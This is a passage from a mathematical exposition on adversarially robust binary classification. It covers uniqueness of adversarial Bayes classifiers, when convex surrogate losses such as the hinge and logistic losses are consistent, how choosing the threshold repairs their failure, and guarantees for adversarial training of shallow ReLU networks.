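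In one dimension, suppose the inputs fill a bounded interval on which p₀ and p₁ are continuously differentiable, and the densities cross at finitely many points, all inside the interval and with different slopes. Then for small enough ε the adversarial Bayes classifier is unique up to degeneracy, and the usual convex losses are consistent. By Frank's first-order condition, a left end a satisfies p₁(a + ε) = p₀(a − ε), so for small ε it must lie near a crossing. Near each crossing, p₁(a + ε) − p₀(a − ε) is strictly monotone in a, so the condition has at most one solution. The same holds for right ends, and the second-order condition determines which kind of end each crossing allows. Each crossing therefore gives at most one boundary point. A classifier that skips a crossing has the wrong label on an interval beside it, which raises its adversarial risk by a fixed amount however small ε is,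 so only the classifier with a boundary point at every crossing remains.

This argument is missing two steps in higher dimensions. The first is to show that every optimal classifier is equivalent to one whose boundary is smooth enough to satisfy the curvature condition. The second is to show that this condition has only one solution near the ordinary boundary. Morris and colleagues show that optimal boundaries lie close to the ordinary one, but they note that the regularity of optimal classifiers is still poorly understood.

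When the ordinary Bayes classifier is not unique, a weak adversary may still select one version of it. Bungert and Stinson (2022), in *Gamma-convergence of a nonlocal perimeter arising in adversarial machine learning*, show that under mild regularity conditions, optimal robust classifiers converge as ε tends to zero to a Bayes classifier with the smallest perimeter, weighted by the data near the boundary. In one of their examples, every threshold from −1 to 1 is optimal without an adversary, but the robust threshold converges to −1 because the classes are imbalanced. Several Bayes classifiers can also share the smallest perimeter, as in the coin-flip example, where neither constant classifier has a boundary.

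### Adversaries who pay for distance

*Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* (Kim and Kwon, September 2026) proves uniqueness in any dimension, but for a different adversary. The paper studies how the lowest adversarial risk varies from sample to sample, and this analysis requires optimal solutions to be unique. Its adversary may move an example any distance but incurs a penalty for doing so. A typical penalty for moving it from x to x′ is (‖x − x′‖/ε)^p, with p > 1. The adversary gains at most 1 from a misclassified example, so it never benefits from a move longer than ε. The paper's classifiers output probabilities instead of a fixed label.

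Kim and Kwon prove that there is exactly one optimal attack if the classes have densities and connected supports, and the penalty for moving data is strictly convex and grows fast enough with distance. With two classes, the robust classifier is also unique, except when the optimal attack pairs off all the data. For example, if two equally common classes have the same distribution, the only optimal attack is to leave everything in place, but both constant classifiers are optimal.

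Kim and Kwon's theorem excludes the adversary with a hard limit of ε, whose penalty for moving a point is zero up to distance ε and infinite beyond it. They call this penalty too singular and give a three-class example in which shifting one point mass by an arbitrarily small distance changes the lowest error from 2/3 to 1/3.

As p grows, the penalty (‖x − x′‖/ε)^p approaches the hard limit, but uniqueness may not carry over. In the step example at ε = 0.1, both classes have densities and connected supports, and the adversary's penalty for pairing off all the data would exceed its gain. So for every p > 1 there is one optimal attack and one robust classifier. Under the hard limit, every threshold from −0.1 to 0.1 is optimal, and so are many attacks.

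## Can a failing convex loss be repaired, and does the failure arise in trained models?

In a failing sequence, the scores near a tie shrink towards zero but keep mixed signs, so cutting them off at zero produces errors. In the step example, a slightly higher or lower cut-off would give the whole tied region one label, which is optimal. More generally, for every distribution, if a function's convex surrogate risk is close to the minimum, some cut-off gives a classifier whose adversarial error is also close to the minimum.

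### The hinge risk as an average over cut-offs

For a score function f, let Aₜ be the set where f > t, so that A₀ is the usual classifier. Take an example labelled +1. Its worst loss comes from the lowest score within the adversary's reach, and the adversary can make Aₜ misclassify it exactly when t is at least that score. Since φ falls to zero, the loss at a score a is the integral of −φ′(t) over all t above a. The worst loss is therefore the integral of −φ′(t) over the cut-offs at which the adversary succeeds. The same reasoning for label −1, with the highest score within reach, gives

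Rφᵋ(f) = ∫ [−φ′(t) P₁((Aₜᶜ)ᵋ) − φ′(−t) P₀(Aₜᵋ)] dt,

where t runs over the whole real line. Li and Telgarsky (2023), in *On Achieving Optimal Adversarial Test Error*, proved this formula for convex losses with a continuous derivative.

The hinge loss has a kink at 1, but the derivation still works. Its slope is −1 below 1 and 0 above, so both weights equal 1 for t between −1 and 1. Clipping f to [−1, 1] changes no prediction at the cut-off 0 and never raises the hinge risk. After clipping,

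Rφᵋ(f) = ∫₋₁¹ Rᵋ(Aₜ) dt.

The lowest adversarial hinge risk is twice the lowest adversarial error, so the excess hinge risk is the integral of the excess errors of the sets Aₜ. If we draw t uniformly from [−1, 1], the expected excess error is half the excess hinge risk, or less than half if f was not clipped. This holds for every distribution, even those without a density.

In the standard counterexample, fₙ is 1/n everywhere except at the origin, where it is −1/n. Cut-offs below −1/n label everything +1, and cut-offs of 1/n or more label everything −1. Both give an error of 1/2. The cut-offs in between form an interval of length 2/n and give an error of 1. Integrating the error over the cut-offs gives 1 + 1/n, the hinge risk found earlier. The cut-off 0 lies in the interval with error 1 for every n, but that interval shrinks as n grows, so its contribution to the risk tends to 0.

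Fixing a different cut-off in advance doesn't repair the hinge loss. At a tie, every constant score between −1 and 1 has the same expected hinge loss, so the scores could instead fall just above and below 0.3, and a cut-off of 0.3 would fail. One has to choose the cut-off after seeing f.

The choice need not be random, since some cut-off does at least as well as the average. In *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023) show more generally that for any randomised binary classifier, some deterministic classifier is at least as robust. Hiding a random cut-off from the adversary wouldn't help either, because the adversary does best by moving a +1 example to the lowest-scoring point it can reach, whatever the cut-off.

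Bungert and colleagues had found a version of this for exact minimisers. They let a classifier take any value u(x) between 0 and 1, which turns the search for an optimal set into a convex problem with the same minimum. They then recover optimal sets from the level sets of a solution. With u = (1 + f)/2, their objective is half the adversarial hinge risk of f.

### Why zero works when the classifier is unique

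The integral also gives a short proof of consistency for the hinge loss. If the excess hinge risk is small, there are cut-offs s < 0 and u > 0 for which Aₛ and Aᵤ are both nearly optimal. The usual classifier A₀ contains Aᵤ and lies inside Aₛ, so under attack it misclassifies no more +1 examples than Aᵤ does and no more −1 examples than Aₛ does.

If the data have a density and the adversarial Bayes classifier is unique up to degeneracy, the lowest risk, as a function of the share of +1 examples, has no kink at the actual share. All nearly optimal classifiers therefore have nearly the same two class errors. The error of A₀ is at most the sum of two such class errors, and that sum is close to the minimum. Without uniqueness, Aₛ and Aᵤ can be different kinds of optimal classifier, and A₀ can have the weaknesses of both, as the classifier with the thin stripe does.

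Choosing the cut-off also removes the slow convergence near ties. For the two Gaussians with Δ = 1, σ = 1 and ε = 0.25, a classifier with an excess hinge risk of 0.0001 can make about 120 additional errors per 10,000 examples at the cut-off 0, but at most 0.5 at the best cut-off.

### Smooth convex losses

For a smooth loss, the two class weights vary with the cut-off t. Li and Telgarsky show that a single function minimizes the weighted error at every cut-off. As t rises, class −1 counts for more, and by the union and intersection lemma we can choose optimal sets that shrink. These sets are the superlevel sets of the function. The excess surrogate risk of f is therefore the integral of its weighted excess errors over t.

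Let m be the lowest adversarial error and b the lowest adversarial error of Aₜ over all t. At the cut-off t, the smaller class weight is −φ′(|t|) and the larger is −φ′(−|t|). The weighted error of Aₜ is at least b times the smaller weight, and the lowest weighted error is at most m times the larger. Integrating the difference wherever it is positive gives

excess surrogate risk ≥ 2(b + m) Ψ((b − m)/(b + m)),

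with the function Ψ from the ordinary risk bound of Bartlett and colleagues. For the hinge loss, Ψ(θ) = θ, and the right-hand side is 2(b − m), as before. For the logistic loss, Ψ(θ) is at least θ²/2, so if the excess logistic risk is z, then

b − m ≤ √((b + m)z).

Since b is at most 1 and m is at most 1/2, this is at most 1.22√z, which is Li and Telgarsky's bound. If f is bounded, extreme cut-offs give the two constant classifiers, so b is at most 1/2 and the bound improves to √z. An excess logistic risk of 0.0001 then guarantees that the error at the best cut-off is within 1 percentage point of the optimum.

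With the logistic loss, a fixed cut-off close to zero almost works. At the cut-off t, an error on class −1 counts eᵗ times as much as one on class +1, which is equivalent to changing the class shares slightly. At all but countably many shares, the optimal classifiers all have the same class errors, so the squeezing argument for A₀ also works for Aₜ at all but countably many values of t. In the limit, Aₜ is optimal for the altered shares, and its excess error at the true shares is at most |t|/2, so a cut-off of 0.01 adds at most half a percentage point to the error. But training has to be very precise before this limit matters, because at a tie the expected logistic loss of a score of 0.01 is only 0.0000125 above that of a zero score.

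### What adversarial training can achieve

Several researchers had proposed non-convex losses in response to the inconsistency of convex ones. Li and Telgarsky argue that convex losses are suitable if one chooses the cut-off well, and prove that a form of adversarial training minimises the adversarial logistic risk.

The networks have one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Gradient descent trains only the weights going into that layer. At each step, the algorithm finds the exact worst permitted perturbation of every training example. It stops once the weights have moved a set distance from their random starting values, and keeps the weights that gave the lowest adversarial risk on the training data.

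With n training examples, √n hidden units, n steps and suitable scaling, the adversarial logistic risk on new data tends to the lowest value that any measurable function can achieve as n grows. The proof shows that the trained network does about as well on the training set as any reference network near the starting weights. It also shows that training and test risk are close for all such networks, and that some reference network is nearly optimal. When the perturbations have a fixed size, the bound on the difference between training and test risk grows with the number of hidden units, so that number must grow more slowly than the number of training examples.

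This result concerns the surrogate risk, so it doesn't conflict with the theorem of Meunier and colleagues. Concluding that the classification error is also optimal requires either the best cut-off or, for data with a density, a unique adversarial Bayes classifier. Li and Telgarsky use a two-point version of the standard counterexample to show that a cut-off of 0 can fail, and Frank also notes that their bound requires minimising over the cut-off.

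Finding a good cut-off is easy in principle. It requires only the lowest score within reach of each held-out example labelled +1 and the highest score within reach of each one labelled −1. These scores determine the adversarial error at every cut-off, so each example needs only one attack. In practice, attacks don't always find the worst point, so the estimated errors are too low. Li and Telgarsky's proof also assumes a perfect attack during training. In the proof, the weights stay so close to their starting values that the network is almost linear in them, so the analysis probably covers only a much earlier stage of training than the one at which practitioners stop.

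The repair is harder with more than two classes, where a classifier compares several scores instead of thresholding one. Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, construct multiclass distributions for which randomising significantly lowers the best achievable adversarial error. Replacing a random rule with a fixed one can therefore increase the adversarial error in the multiclass case.

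Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, also avoid the problem of choosing a surrogate loss by not using one. They estimate η by fitting polynomials in small cells and predict +1 where the estimate is at least 1/2. To protect the classifier, they use larger cells when the adversary is stronger. If η changes at a bounded rate and the sample is large, the best cell width is of order √ε, or 0.1 for ε = 0.01 if we ignore constants. Their method achieves the best possible worst-case rate, but they measure error against the ordinary Bayes error, so at a fixed radius the result doesn't imply convergence to the adversarial optimum. They also assume that η is rarely close to 1/2. On coin-flip data the estimates would fluctuate around 1/2, and the classifier could have the same mixed labels as one obtained from a failing convex loss.

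### Ties in a finite training set

Frank's equivalence requires a density, so it does not apply to a training set, which consists of isolated points. Convex losses are still consistent for a training set if some attack that is optimal against the loss creates no ties, for example when examples with different labels are always more than 2ε apart.

When examples with different labels are less than 2ε apart, ties arise easily because every training example has the same weight. Suppose a +1 example and a −1 example are less than 2ε apart, and neither is within 2ε of any other example with the opposite label. The adversary can move both to the same point, where they tie. An optimal classifier gets one of them right. A function with tiny scores of both signs in the region where the adversary can move either example gets both wrong, yet its surrogate risk is almost optimal. With k such pairs among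 N examples, the training error under attack can be k/N above its minimum, however small the excess surrogate risk.

Unequal conflicts do not cause a convex loss to fail. If one +1 example is within reach of two −1 examples and there are no other conflicts, an optimal attack makes label +1 half as likely as label −1, so the two labels do not tie.

These statements concern error on the training set. Consistency by itself is too weak a property for new data because, as *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (Zhong, 2025) points out, it describes a limit and gives no guarantee for a function that only approximately minimises the loss on a finite sample.

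### Which functions does training find?

Inconsistency means that some minimising sequence fails, but an optimiser may never produce that sequence. For example, suppose a linear score f(x) = w·x + b is trained adversarially on a sample with a differentiable convex loss. The adversary lowers the margin of every example by ε‖w‖∗, where ‖·‖∗ is the dual of the adversary's norm. Starting from w = 0 with the best constant b, a small w changes the risk in proportion to 2ε‖w‖∗ − w·(m₊ − m₋), where m₊ and m₋ are the sample means of the two classes. Because the training problem is convex, w = 0 is optimal exactly when the sample means are at most 2ε apart in the adversary's norm.

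For two equally common Gaussians with means Δ apart, convex losses are inconsistent when ε ≥ Δ/2. But when ε > Δ/2 and the sample is large, the exact solution for linear scores is w = 0, which predicts the same label everywhere. This is optimal, so the failure doesn't occur.

The failure can return when training stops just short of the exact solution. With coin-flip labels on [−1, 1], the linear scores x/n are a minimising sequence with an adversarial error of (1 + ε)/2 instead of 1/2. An optimiser that ended with a tiny slope and b = 0 would produce a classifier with this error.

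Restricting the function class can also rule out some failures. In the step example, the bad functions change sign three times. A score that increases with x changes sign only once, and if its surrogate risk is close to the minimum, it must change sign in or very near the tied region, where every position for the sign change is optimal. Neural networks, however, can represent the stripe, and neither Frank's theorem nor Li and Telgarsky's shows that training avoids it.

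Zhong shows that, for restricted classes satisfying mild assumptions, no convex adversarial surrogate gives an informative bound on the adversarial error that holds for all distributions.

### How much damage is likely?

Minimising a convex loss can at most double the lowest achievable adversarial error in the limit, as it does in the standard counterexample. Any label is wrong half the time at a tie, so the lowest error is at least half the probability of a tie after an optimal attack. The excess error of a minimising sequence is, in the limit, at most half that probability, so it cannot exceed the lowest error.

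This matters for tasks such as image recognition, where the perturbations are meant to be too small for people to notice. Suppose people label the images in a two-class task with a 2% error rate, and perturbations never change their answers. Human judgement is then a classifier with an adversarial error of 2%, so the optimal adversarial error is at most 2%, and a failing convex loss can add at most 2 percentage points in the limit.

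The damage can be larger when labels are noisy or the perturbation radius is large. Frank calls failing distributions atypical, which is accurate for exact failure. The Gaussians fail only when the adversary is strong enough to make every classifier useless, and the step example fails at small radii only if the classes balance exactly. But training stops at a positive excess risk, where a near-tie is almost as harmful as a tie, as in the nearly balanced step example. Distributions close to a failing one are much more common than failing ones, so they matter more than the word "atypical" suggests.

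The usual experiments on adversarial training don't separate this effect from others. Li and Telgarsky cite a network that reached 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, after ordinary training. After adversarial training, the accuracy was 46% when an attack could change each coordinate by up to 8/255. An unsuitable loss could contribute to this gap, but so could too little data, too small a network or a low limit on the accuracy that any classifier can reach under attack.

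They also plot the errors of an adversarially trained network during training. The plots show another problem, robust overfitting, in which the error on attacked test images rises quickly after a certain point while the error on attacked training images keeps falling. With an inconsistent loss, the surrogate risk could instead approach its minimum while the error on the same data stayed too high.

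In a two-class task, one could look for the failure by comparing the adversarial error at cut-off 0 with the error at cut-offs slightly above and below it. If tiny scores of mixed sign cause the failure, the error should have a narrow peak around zero, as it does for fₙ in the standard counterexample.
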